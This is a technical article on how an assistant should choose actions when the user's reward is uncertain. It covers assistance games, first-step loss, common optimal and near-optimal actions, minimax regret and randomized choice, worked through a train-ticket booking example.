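# Acting under reward uncertainty when no action is good for every candidate reward

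## The decision problem and a worked example

Acting under reward uncertainty means choosing on behalf of someone whose goals are only partly known. Researchers study it mostly within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act so as to collect a numerical reward. The problem commonly arises when a person hands over a task without explaining everything that matters, and the assistant has to start anyway. Often the same first step suits every goal the person might have, but sometimes no first step does.

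### Rewards, policies and assistance games

A reward function assigns a number to each situation, with higher numbers for situations the user likes better. It is often a weighted sum. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from people, the reward of a state is w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists measurable features of the state and w lists the weights the user gives them. The robot has to infer the weights from human teaching, which can leave some of them undetermined. If a person has only demonstrated carrying a cup across an empty table, the demonstrations don't show how far the cup should stay from a laptop. Each possible setting of the undetermined weights gives a candidate reward, which is a reward function the assistant thinks the user may hold.

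The usual model for rewards that accrue over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Usually it also has a discount factor, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and its value under a reward function R is the total discounted reward it earns on average. Its regret is the best value attainable under R minus its own value under R. An assistant with several candidate reward functions has a separate regret for each, and it does not know which of these regrets the user will experience.

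It also needs a prior, meaning a probability for each candidate before further evidence comes in. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the reward as a hidden variable whose distribution depends on the preference data and the context of use.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the assistance game, which models the human user as a second player alongside the assistant. The game starts with a world state and a reward parameter θ drawn from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Because they share this reward, the human has reason to teach and the assistant has reason to learn, without an extra reward term for either.

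They also proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent who cannot see θ, which is part of the state (a partially observable MDP, or POMDP). So some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's current belief about θ. With two candidates, a single probability p can represent that belief, and two are enough to produce a disagreement. Assistance games can have many more candidates. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), earlier experiments mostly had around ten possible goals or fewer, while the paper's own game, in which an assistant helps to build houses in a Minecraft-like world, has about 10^400.

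*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified game with repeated rounds. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees only that act and responds, and both receive the payoff. The paper's "assistance regret" compares the pair's total payoff with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. This is a milder standard than regret as defined above. For example, if the human had only one possible act, and so could not signal, the benchmark assistant would have to give the same response to every preference, as the real one would. Efficient algorithms can approach 1 − 1/e of the benchmark, about 63 percent, but the paper proves that none can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe they are not.

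All of this concerns players who have time to signal and respond. A first step may come before any signal has arrived.

### What "good for every candidate" can mean

For a given candidate R, let V(R) be the best value attainable from the starting state, and let Q(R, a) be the value of taking action a first and then playing optimally for R. The difference,

L(R, a) = V(R) − Q(R, a),

is the first-step loss of a under R. People who call an action good under every candidate may have any of three things in mind.

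The strictest requirement is that the action be optimal for each candidate, so that L(R, a) = 0 for every R. Such an action is a common optimal action. A looser requirement is that the action come within a stated margin ε of optimal for each candidate, so that L(R, a) ≤ ε for every R. A third requirement is only that the action beat the default under each candidate, where the default is whatever happens if the assistant takes no initiative. An action that meets this requirement is a common improvement. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) includes an explicit "no-op" action as the default, and compares what the agent could still achieve after acting with what it could achieve after doing nothing.

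An action can easily pass one of these three tests and fail another. It can beat a poor default under every candidate and still fall far short of the best action. An action that is optimal under every candidate can fail to be a strict improvement, because the default may already be optimal under one of them. Only the margin test depends on the units of reward. Multiplying one candidate reward by a hundred doesn't change its optimal actions or its ranking of any action against the default, but a loss that was within the margin may now be far outside it. So anyone who uses a margin, or averages over candidates, has to put the rewards on a common scale first. *Asking Smarter Questions* does something similar by capping the length of the weight vector at 1.

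First-step loss also assumes optimal play for R from the second step onwards, which in practice means that the assistant learns the true reward right after its first move. If it learns the reward later, or never, the regret can exceed the first-step loss.

### When a shared first step exists

Rohin Shah, lead author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, described an example in an interview on the podcast TalkRL. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the robot's guess would probably be wrong. But the crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make the dough now, ask Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. Making the dough has a first-step loss of zero under each of the three candidate rewards. The rewards differ only at a later step, when Alice is there to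 tell the robot which filling she wants.

Adding one candidate is enough to create a first-step conflict, in which no first action is optimal for every candidate. Suppose that under a fourth candidate, Alice wants no pie and would like the last of the flour kept for bread. Making the dough is then a mistake under that candidate, and waiting is a mistake under the other three because dinner will be late.

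Many real cases of preparation lie in between. In the house-building game of Laidlaw and colleagues, digging the foundation requires very little knowledge of the goal, while adding the final decorations requires specific knowledge. Turner and colleagues mention a driver between fares who moves to a place within quick reach of a range of likely customers. That place may well not be the closest one to any of them, in which case it would be a sensible place to wait without being optimal for any single customer.

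### Two clients and one train ticket

A user asks her software assistant to book her a train to the client on Friday, then goes into a meeting. She has two clients, one in York and one in Bath. On every earlier trip, she visited the client with the larger open order, who had also waited longer for a visit. This week the York client has the larger order, but the Bath client has waited longer. The assistant cannot tell from her past trips which feature mattered, so two candidate rewards remain. The York reward has probability p and the Bath reward has probability 1 − p.

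An advance ticket to either city costs £20, and the offer ends within the hour. On Friday the same journey will cost £30 at the station. Count one point for every pound she saves against the station fare. The options are then:

- Action A is to buy the York ticket. If she meant York, she saves 10. If she meant Bath, she has to buy a Bath ticket at the station anyway, and she loses h on the useless one.
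- Action B is to buy the Bath ticket, with the payoffs reversed.
- Action C, where the railway offers it, is a pass valid on both lines, at a price that saves her m whichever client she meant.
- Doing nothing pays 0. She buys her own ticket on Friday.
- Asking means calling her out of the meeting, a nuisance worth c. The assistant then buys the right ticket, for a net payoff of 10 − c.

The size of h depends on the refund rules. If the railway refunds everything but a £4 fee, h is 4. If it refunds nothing, h is 20.

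| First action | York reward, h = 4 | Bath reward, h = 4 | York reward, h = 20 | Bath reward, h = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: York ticket | 10 | −4 | 10 | −20 |
| B: Bath ticket | −4 | 10 | −20 | 10 |
| C: pass for both lines | m | m | m | m |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then buy | 10 − c | 10 − c | 10 − c | 10 − c |

The conflict arises only if m is below 10 and c is above 0. If the pass were as cheap as an advance ticket, or if she did not mind the call at all, that option would match the best payoff under both rewards. The assistant must also be limited to one purchase. Otherwise, at h = 4, it could buy both tickets and return the wrong one once it knew which one that was, for £24 in all, which amounts to a compromise with m = 6.

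The pass also shows why the three meanings of "good" need separating. Suppose it costs £28, so that m = 2. It is a common improvement, because it beats doing nothing under both rewards. It is optimal under neither, and it falls 8 short of the best ticket under each, so it is near-optimal only if the accepted margin is at least 8. Doing nothing falls 10 short under each, so a margin of 10 would count even that as good for every candidate.

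Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example of an option like C. An assistant can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each for a user whose relative preference for the two is unknown. If she values only one of them, and each is equally likely to be the one she values, then 90 of a single item is worth 45 on average and the mixed batch is worth 50. The mixed batch has the highest expected value, although it is not the best choice under either reward.

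### When doing nothing beats a guess

Now take away the pass and the telephone, so that the assistant can only buy a ticket or leave things alone. The expected payoff of the York ticket is

10p − h(1 − p) = (10 + h)p − h,

which is above zero only when p exceeds h/(10 + h). By the same arithmetic the Bath ticket beats doing nothing only when p is below 10/(10 + h).

At h = 4, the York ticket is worth buying when p is above 2/7 (about 0.29) and the Bath ticket when p is below 5/7 (about 0.71). These ranges overlap, so at least one ticket beats doing nothing whatever p is. At even odds, each is worth 3 on average. At h = 20, the York ticket is worth buying only when p is above 2/3 and the Bath ticket only when p is below 1/3, so neither is worth buying when p is between 1/3 and 2/3. At even odds, each ticket loses 5 on average, so doing nothing has the higher expected value. This gap between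 the ranges appears once h exceeds 10, the point where a wrong ticket costs as much as a right one saves.

Horvitz set out the general version of this threshold in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a program that scanned the email a user was reading and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and the possible losses, LookOut waited, asked, or opened the calendar. The program should act when the probability exceeds p*, the value at which acting and not acting have equal expected utility. This value is the loss from acting when the user does not want it, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from acting when the user does want it. With a loss of h and a gain of 10, p* is h/(10 + h).

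For LookOut, leaving the user alone is correct when there is nothing to schedule, but in the train case it is wrong whichever client she meant, because it loses £10 for certain. At h = 20, it still does better than the alternatives over the whole middle third of probabilities.

These comparisons use averages. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues justify this by noting that once an assistant can learn nothing more about θ, the policy with the highest expected reward is optimal for the mean of the candidates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* objects that maximizing expected reward is not enough when the variance is large, and recommends cautious behavior or human review in safety-critical settings. At h = 20 and even odds, the two views agree because buying nothing already has the best average. At h = 4 they can differ, because a ticket is worth 3 on average but has an even chance of losing 4. Whether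 that risk is a reason not to buy depends on the decision rule.

The example also assumes that the user has made up her mind. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that people sometimes cannot rank two options. They prove that someone who has to choose anyway will look erratic to the assistant, since she may reverse her choice from one occasion to the next. If the user has not decided between York and Bath, a phone call cannot reveal a settled preference, and 10 − c overstates the payoff of asking.

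With the pass and the telephone available again, the assistant has four ways to respond to a first-step conflict: it can take a compromise action, choose at random between the tickets, do nothing, or ask before it acts.

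## Mathematical conditions for an action that suits every candidate reward

Optimality, near-optimality and common improvement each need their own test. Each test uses a table like the one for the train tickets, with a row for each action and a column for each candidate reward. Some of the tests have published proofs, mostly in papers about games or hidden states rather than assistants, and the others can be proved in a few lines of algebra.

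The probability of candidate R is p(R). V(R), Q(R, a) and the first-step loss L(R, a) = V(R) − Q(R, a) are defined as before, and the loss is never negative. We assume that there are finitely many actions and candidates, and that every candidate has positive probability.

### An action that is optimal for every candidate

The most direct test for a common optimal action is to list each candidate's optimal actions and look for one that appears on every list. This only restates the definition, but it has a useful geometric form. Each action can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its values under the different candidates. The ideal point has every candidate's best value as its coordinates, and a common optimal action exists exactly when some action's point is the ideal point. In the train example with h = 4, if the only options are the two tickets and doing nothing, the points are (10,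 −4), (−4, 10) and (0, 0). The ideal point is (10, 10), which no action reaches.

Averages give another form of the test. For any action a,

Σ p(R) V(R) − Σ p(R) Q(R, a) = Σ p(R) L(R, a).

The right-hand side adds up non-negative losses with positive weights, so it is zero exactly when a has no loss under any candidate. Taking the action that makes it smallest gives

Σ p(R) V(R) − maxₐ Σ p(R) Q(R, a) = minₐ Σ p(R) L(R, a).

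So a common optimal action exists exactly when the average of the best values equals the best value under the averaged reward.

The gap between these two quantities is the value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from learning the true reward before acting. An assistant that learns it first gets V(R) whenever R is the true reward, so it averages Σ p(R) V(R). An assistant that doesn't must pick a single action for all candidates, and the best it can average is maxₐ Σ p(R) Q(R, a). A common optimal action therefore exists exactly when the value of perfect information is zero. *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026), which cites Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) for the concept, gives the intuition that knowing the costs would be worthless if the best decision never changed with them. In the train example at even odds, an informed assistant saves 10. An uninformed one averages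 3 at h = 4 and 0 at h = 20, so the information is worth 7 in the first case and 10 in the second.

*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent that cannot see the full physical state of its surroundings. The loss that no policy can avoid is zero exactly when some action is optimal with probability 1. An assistance game makes the reward parameter part of the hidden state, so the result carries over to hidden rewards.

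They also show how large the loss must be when the best actions conflict. Suppose the best action under R₁ beats every alternative by at least Δ₁, and a different action is best under R₂ by at least Δ₂. Then the unavoidable loss is at least the smaller of p(R₁)Δ₁ and p(R₂)Δ₂. The right train ticket beats the runner-up, doing nothing, by 10, which gives a lower bound of 5 at even odds. The true figures of 7 and 10 are higher because the bound ignores how bad the wrong ticket is. For exactly two actions, Meng and colleagues give a formula with no slack. Let δ be the value of one action minus the value of the other. The unavoidable loss is then

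½ (average of |δ| − |average of δ|).

If the assistant had to buy one of the two tickets at h = 4, δ would be 14 under the York reward and −14 under the Bath reward. At even odds this gives ½(14 − 0) = 7.

The prior affects the size of the gap but not whether it is zero, because each candidate reward's optimal actions are the same under any prior. An assistant that distrusts its prior can therefore weight all candidates equally and still correctly determine whether a common optimum exists.

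Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that a policy that is optimal for two rewards, R₁ and R₂, is also optimal for αR₁ + βR₂, for any non-negative α and β. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is linear in the reward, since it is the sum over states of each state's reward times the expected discounted number of visits to it. If a policy does at least as well as any other under both R₁ and R₂, multiplying the two inequalities by α and β and adding them shows that it also does at least as well under the combination. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) has a similar proof for weighted averages of two rewards.

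This helps when the candidates fill a whole region, such as when a robot knows only a range for each reward weight. Every reward in the region is a weighted average of the rewards at its corners, so a policy that is optimal at every corner is optimal throughout. A finite number of checks therefore covers infinitely many candidates. *Regret Equals Covariance* (2026) gives a geometric version for problems with linear costs, in which the gap is zero exactly when the best value changes linearly over the whole region that the candidates span. If the best value bends at some point in the region, the optimal decision has to change there.

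The converse of Turner's result is false, because a policy can be optimal for the average of two rewards but for neither reward alone, as with the mixed batch of paperclips and staples. Solving for the averaged reward always yields a policy, but only comparing its value with Σ p(R) V(R) shows whether it is optimal for every candidate reward or a compromise between them.

Randomizing doesn't help when no single action is optimal under every candidate reward. If the assistant takes action a with probability q(a), its expected loss under R is Σ q(a) L(R, a), which is zero only if every action in the mixture has zero loss under R. A mixture is therefore optimal under every candidate only if each action in it is too. Turner proves this for policies in an MDP, and *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) gives the one-step version, in which every action in a best-response mixed strategy is itself a best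 response.

### Why agreement in pairs is not enough

Suppose the user has a third client, in Leeds, and the railway now sells only tickets that cover two of the three cities. A ticket saves her 10 if it covers the city she meant; otherwise, the railway refunds it in full and she saves nothing.

| Ticket | York reward | Bath reward | Leeds reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| York and Bath | 10 | 10 | 0 |
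| Bath and Leeds | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| York and Leeds | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Any two rewards share an optimal ticket, but no ticket is optimal under all three. If the assistant could rule out any one client, more information would not help it. With all three equally likely, each ticket has an expected reward of 20/3, or about 6.7, and perfect information is worth about 3.3.

Checking the candidates in groups of three would have exposed the conflict. With k actions, checking groups of k is always enough. If no action suits all the candidates, choose for each action one candidate that it doesn't suit. This gives at most k candidates, and no action suits all of them. The argument works for all three meanings of "good", provided the assistant picks a single action.

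Mixtures need something stronger, because there are infinitely many of them. Helly's theorem, the starting point of the survey *Helly's Theorem* by Amenta, De Loera and Soberón (2015), concerns convex sets, which contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. If every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d-dimensional space share a point, then all the sets in the collection share a point.

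The mixtures of k actions form a convex region of k − 1 dimensions, since their probabilities must add up to 1. For each candidate reward R, the mixtures whose expected loss is at most ε form a convex set inside that region, because averaging two mixtures averages their losses. By Helly's theorem, if every group of k candidates shares a mixture with expected loss at most ε, then all the candidates share one. With two actions, it is therefore enough to check every pair of candidates.

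With three actions, having a suitable action for every pair of rewards does not guarantee one that suits all the rewards, even if randomizing is allowed. In the three-ticket example, at a margin of 3, every pair of rewards has a ticket that loses at most 3 under both. But any mixture of the tickets has an average loss of 10/3 across the three rewards, so it loses more than 3 under at least one of them.

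### An action within a margin of optimal

Some choice is within ε of optimal for every candidate reward exactly when the minimax regret is at most ε. This follows from the definition of minimax regret. Each choice open to the assistant has a largest loss across the candidates, and the minimax regret is the smallest of these largest losses. If it is at most ε, the choice that achieves it is within ε of optimal for every candidate. Conversely, if some choice is within ε of optimal for every candidate, its largest loss is at most ε, so the minimax regret is too. The test applies to first actions if "loss" means first-step loss, and to whole policies if it means regret.

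Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, state the practical half of this for policies. If the minimax-regret policy has a largest regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any feasible reward. Their feasible rewards fill a region with corners. For a fixed policy, regret is a convex function of the reward, so it is largest at a corner, and only the corners need to be checked to find the largest regret, as with Turner's result.

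If the assistant may randomize, it can sometimes satisfy a smaller margin. At h = 4, each ticket has a loss of 0 under one reward and 14 under the other, and doing nothing has a loss of 10 under both, so the smallest margin that any single action satisfies is 10. Choosing between the tickets with a fair coin gives an expected loss of 7 under both rewards. At h = 20, the coin gives an expected loss of 15 under both, so doing nothing, with a loss of 10, is better.

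Comparing minimax regret with the value of perfect information shows that no mixture can get below 7 or 10. The comparison uses the minimax theorem, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) presents for games with a finite payoff table. One player picks a row to make the payoff small, the other picks a column to make it large, and both may randomize. Under the theorem, the value of the game is the same whichever player commits to a mixture first.

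Let the table contain the losses L(R, a). The assistant mixes actions, and an imaginary opponent mixes rewards, which amounts to choosing a prior. If the assistant commits first, the opponent can do no better than put all the probability on the reward with the largest loss, so the value of the game is the minimax regret. If the opponent commits first, the assistant picks the action with the smallest average loss under that prior, and this average loss is the value of perfect information. The two must be equal, so

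minimax regret with randomizing = the largest value of perfect information under any prior.

The priors in the equation include those that rule out some of the candidates. The equation follows easily from the published theorem. It means that a mixture within ε of optimal for every candidate exists exactly when no prior gives perfect information a value above ε. In the train example at h = 4, the value of perfect information is 14 times the smaller of p and 1 − p, which peaks at 7 when p is one half. At h = 20 it peaks at 10. For the three overlapping tickets, the peak is 10/3, and choosing each ticket with probability one third is within 10/3 of optimal for every candidate.

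The margin test generally cannot be run by planning for a single, well-chosen reward, unlike the test for a common optimum, which uses the average reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if one reward function reproduces a ranking of policies based on several rewards, that ranking must come from a weighted sum of them. Ranking policies by their worst value across the candidates fails this condition, unless one candidate gives the lowest value for every policy. Ranking by worst regret also fails it, except in degenerate cases. The margin test therefore takes more computation than one ordinary planning problem.

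### An action that beats the default under every candidate

For common improvement, subtract the default's value from every entry in the table. Let G(R, a) be the gain from action a over the default under reward R, which may be negative. A single action is a common improvement if its whole row is positive. When no such row exists, a mixture may still do the job, and the condition for this is:

*Some mixture of actions has a positive expected gain under every candidate exactly when every prior over the candidates has an action with a positive expected gain.*

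The proof applies the minimax theorem to the gains, which the assistant now tries to maximize and the opponent to minimize. If the assistant commits first, the value of the game is the largest gain that a mixture can guarantee under every reward. This is positive exactly when some mixture gains under all of them. If the opponent commits first, it chooses the prior whose best action has the smallest gain, and that gain is the value. This is positive exactly when every prior has an action with a positive gain. The two values are equal by the theorem, so some mixture gains under every reward exactly when every prior has an action with a positive gain.

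At h = 4, let q be the probability of buying the York ticket, and buy the Bath ticket otherwise. The expected gain is 14q − 4 under the York reward and 10 − 14q under the Bath reward. Both are positive when q lies between 2/7 and 5/7, and both equal 3 when a fair coin decides. For any prior over the two rewards, the ticket with the higher expected gain also gains at least 3 on average, and exactly 3 when the rewards are equally likely.

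At h = 20, the gains are 30q − 20 and 10 − 30q. They add up to −10, so they cannot both be positive. Mixing in some probability of doing nothing brings the total closer to zero but never above it, so no mixture beats the default under both rewards. The prior that rules out an improvement is again even odds, because neither ticket is worth buying at those odds.

Randomizing can thus create a common improvement but never a common optimum. Gains can be positive or negative, so a gain of 10 from one ticket can outweigh a loss of 4 from the other. First-step losses are never negative, so they cannot cancel each other in a mixture. The coin's gain of 3 is an average over tosses, however, and using the coin carries the same risk of losing 4 as choosing a single ticket.

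The same result appears in game theory. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) proves that some mixed strategy strictly dominates a pure strategy exactly when the pure strategy is not a best response to any mixture of the opponent's moves. This is the condition above, with the default as the pure strategy and the prior as the opponent's mixture. The primer's proof, which it credits to Fudenberg and Tirole, separates two convex sets with a plane instead of using the minimax theorem.

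It also covers a weaker kind of improvement, which never loses and gains under at least one candidate. A mixture of this kind exists exactly when, for every prior that gives each candidate some probability, some action has a positive expected gain. The weaker kind is useful when the default is already optimal under one candidate, which makes strict common improvement impossible. For example, suppose a third candidate is that the user wants no trip at all. No purchase can gain under that reward, but if tickets are fully refundable, buying the York ticket gains 10 under the York reward and loses nothing under the others.

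Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* uses the same game to train an apprentice that watches an expert without knowing the expert's reward. The default is the expert's policy, and the candidate rewards are all weighted sums of known features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The value of this game cannot be negative, because for any fixed reward the best policy does at least as well as the expert. When the value is positive, some mixed policy beats the expert under every candidate.

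This result depends on knowing in advance whether each feature is good or bad. Without that knowledge, a reward and its exact opposite could both be candidates. A gain under one would then be an equal loss under the other, so no action could be an improvement under both.

Syed and Schapire also remark that at least one policy in their mixture meets the guarantee on its own, but that policy may differ from one reward to another. In the train case, the York ticket meets the coin's guarantee of 3 under the York reward, and the Bath ticket meets it under the Bath reward. An assistant that doesn't know the reward can't tell which ticket to keep, so the remark doesn't let it replace a randomized common improvement with a single action.

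### Common policies and common first actions

The same tests apply to whole policies, with a policy in place of the action and the policy's total value in place of Q(R, a). The policy must then work without later information about the reward, whereas first-step loss is calculated as if the agent will have that information.

*Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) applies first-step loss to every stage of a task and proves that a policy's total regret equals the expected sum of these losses. This result is a version of a 2002 lemma by Kakade and Langford. Since none of the losses is negative, a policy with zero regret must have zero loss at its first step. Every common optimal policy therefore begins with a common optimal action.

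A single reward always has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, by a standard theorem that appears in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014). Several rewards may have no such policy in common. Turner's dissertation shows that, for a single reward, following one such policy in some states and another elsewhere is still optimal. So a policy that is optimal from every state for every candidate reward exists exactly when the candidates share an optimal action in each state. Any such policy takes only shared optimal actions, and choosing a shared optimal action in each state gives such a policy.

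This state-by-state check works only for exact optimality. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a small process with four possible policies, in which any reward that makes three of them optimal makes the fourth optimal too. If the three need only be near-optimal, a reward can make them so without making the fourth near-optimal. For example, if a policy makes two choices, each second-best choice lowers its total reward by 3, and near-optimal means within 4 of the best total, then a policy with one second-best choice is near-optimal, but a policy with two falls short by 6 and is not. In general, a policy that stays within ε of optimal at each of H steps may be as much as Hε from optimal overall.

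Policies also make Helly's theorem harder to use, because a task with many states has an enormous number of policies and checking groups of that size would be useless. When rewards are weighted sums of d features, we can instead describe each policy by its expected discounted total of each feature, as Syed and Schapire do. The policies and their mixtures then form a convex region in d dimensions, and each candidate's near-optimal set is a convex part of that region. Checking groups of d + 1 candidates is therefore enough, however many policies there are.

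The assistant should not mix policies by averaging their action probabilities in each state, because *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the set of stationary optimal policies need not be convex. For example, suppose one robot policy goes straight to the goal and never enters a side room, where it would take a wrong turn. Another policy goes through the side room and turns correctly. Both always reach the goal, but their average enters the side room half the time and takes the wrong turn on half of those visits, so it fails a quarter of the time. The assistant can avoid this by tossing a coin at the start to choose one policy and following it throughout.

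Candidate rewards can share an optimal first action without sharing an optimal policy. In the pie example, suppose the right filling is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the three fillings are equally likely. Making the dough has no first-step loss, so if the robot will learn which filling Alice wants before it has to choose one, learning it before making the dough is worth nothing. But if the robot would otherwise never learn this, it can average at most 1/3, so the same information is worth 2/3.

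Here the dough is the right start in either case. In other tasks, a first action that is optimal under every candidate reward is the wrong start for an assistant that learns nothing more. Suppose the railway offers to hold both advance fares until the evening at no charge, but taking the hold means giving up a pass for both lines that is on sale only now and saves the user 9. Under either reward, the best plan is to take the hold and then buy the right ticket, which saves 10. The hold therefore has a first-step loss of 0, and the pass has a first-step loss of 1. The hold turns out better if the user comes out of her meeting in time to name the city. Otherwise the assistant has to choose without knowing the city, which at even odds is worth 3 at h = 4 and 0 at h = 20, while the pass would have saved 9. The hold has the higher expected value only if the chance that she is free in time exceeds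 6/7 at h = 4, or 9/10 at h = 20.

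## Theory of compromise actions and random choice

In a first-step conflict, every available action falls short of the best under at least one candidate reward, so the assistant needs a rule for which shortfall to accept. Most of the theory uses one of three rules: highest expected value, minimax regret, or maximin, which picks the action with the highest worst-case value across the candidates. Maximin and minimax regret ignore the candidates' probabilities once the list of candidates is set.

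### Three decision rules on the train tickets

Leave the telephone aside, so that the assistant can buy the York ticket, the Bath ticket or the pass that saves m under both rewards, or do nothing. It can also toss a fair coin to choose between the tickets, which saves (10 − h)/2 on average under each reward. That is 3 when a wrong ticket loses 4, and −5 when it loses 20. At even odds the three rules lead to these choices:

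| Case | Expected value | Maximin or minimax regret, no randomizing | Maximin or minimax regret, randomizing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 4, no pass | Either ticket, or the coin | Nothing | Coin |
| h = 4, m = 2 | Either ticket, or the coin | Pass | Coin |
| h = 4, m = 6 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| h = 20, no pass | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| h = 20, m = 2 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

When the odds are not even, only the expected-value column changes. The York ticket has a higher expected value than the pass when p exceeds (m + h)/(10 + h). For m = 6, this threshold is 5/7 at h = 4 and 13/15 at h = 20. At h = 4 with no pass, an assistant that is 90 percent sure of York can expect to save 8.6 with the York ticket. Under the other two rules, it still tosses the coin, which saves 3 on average.

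Maximin and minimax regret agree throughout the table because the best attainable saving is 10 under both rewards, so the lowest value and the largest regret always add up to 10. A small change can make them disagree. Suppose the Bath client's office is far from the station, and the user will need a £15 taxi if she goes there, whichever ticket she holds. Every payoff under the Bath reward then falls by 15. At h = 4, doing nothing now has a worst value of −15, the York ticket −19 and the Bath ticket −5, so under maximin the assistant buys the Bath ticket outright. The assistant can't affect the taxi fare, but the fare makes Bath the worst case for every action, and maximin compares actions only by their worst cases. The regrets don't change, because the best attainable value under the Bath reward also falls by 15.

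Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret because it penalizes a policy under a reward only if some other policy would have done better under that reward. They also note that Savage, who first suggested the criterion, did not endorse it.

### How much a mixture of two actions can save

The coin is a special case of a general formula. Suppose the York ticket has regret a if the user meant Bath, and the Bath ticket has regret b if she meant York. If the assistant buys the York ticket with probability q, its expected regret is qa under the Bath reward and (1 − q)b under the York reward. Raising q increases the first and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal. This happens at

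q = b/(a + b), where both expected regrets equal ab/(a + b).

Without randomizing, the better of the two tickets has a worst-case regret of a or b, whichever is smaller. The mixture always reduces this regret, but by at most half. The reduction reaches half only when a = b, as in the train example at h = 4, where the regret falls from 14 to 7.

*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts that the economist Charles Manski proved the result in 2007 for a planner who divides a population between two treatments. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the same formula and adds that, with two actions, the minimax-regret solution always randomizes when each action is better in some possible state of the world. *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare* (Cui and Han, 2025) also contains the result, for a case where the data show only that a treatment's effect lies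 between a negative number L and a positive number U. The solution is to treat with probability U/(U − L). Apart from sampling error, this keeps regret to at most −LU/(U − L), while the corresponding bound for a yes-or-no rule is the smaller of U and −L.

A compromise action competes with this mixture. Let its regrets be c₁ under the York reward and c₂ under the Bath reward. To beat it under both, the mixture needs (1 − q)b < c₁ and qa < c₂, and some q satisfies both conditions exactly when

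c₁/b + c₂/a > 1.

The pass has a regret of 10 − m under each reward, and a wrong ticket has a regret of 10 + h. Substituting these gives 2(10 − m) > 10 + h, so the coin beats the pass under both rewards only when m is below (10 − h)/2. At h = 4 the threshold is 3, so the coin does better on average than the £28 pass, which saves 2, whichever client the user meant. When h is 10 or more, the coin can't beat any pass that saves money.

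### Regan and Boutilier's program

A longer task has too many policies to list in a table, so Regan and Boutilier describe each policy by its visitation frequencies. The frequency f(s, a) is the probability of being in state s and taking action a, discounted and added up over all time steps. A policy's value under a reward r is the sum of r(s, a)f(s, a) over all states and actions, written r · f. A set of frequencies is possible exactly when the discounted visits to each state equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. Dividing f(s, a) by the total frequency of state s gives the probability that the policy takes a in s.

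This description also solves the problem with averaging policies. If the robot in the side-room example averages visitation frequencies instead of action probabilities, all the visits to the side room come from the policy that turns correctly there, so the averaged policy also turns correctly.

The program works as a contest with an imaginary adversary. The assistant chooses f. The adversary then chooses a reward r from the feasible region, together with a rival policy g that is optimal for r, so as to make the assistant's regret r · g − r · f as large as possible. The assistant wants the smallest δ for which some f satisfies

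r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every feasible r and every policy g.

That gives infinitely many constraints. Only the corners of the region matter, but there can be too many to check. With ten states, five actions, and separate upper and lower bounds on the reward for each state-action pair, there are 2⁵⁰ corners, about 10¹⁵.

Constraint generation avoids listing every pair (r, g). A master problem finds the best f against a short list of pairs. A subproblem then fixes f and finds the pair that gives it the most regret. If this regret is no larger than the master problem's δ, f is optimal. Otherwise, the new pair goes on the list and the master problem runs again.

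In the train ticket example with h = 4, the procedure takes two rounds. The list starts with one pair, the York reward with the York ticket as its rival. The master problem returns the York ticket with δ = 0. The subproblem then finds the pair of the Bath reward and the Bath ticket, which gives the York ticket a regret of 14. With both pairs on the list, the master problem returns the fair coin with δ = 7 if the pass saves less than 3, or the pass with δ = 4 if it saves 6. No reward between York and Bath gives either solution more regret than its δ, so the procedure stops.

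The master problem is a linear program. The subproblem is harder because the reward and the rival policy are both unknown, and it needs a binary variable for every state-action pair. Stopping early still gives bounds on the minimax regret. The master's δ is a lower bound, and the subproblem's solution gives the worst-case regret of the current policy, which is an upper bound.

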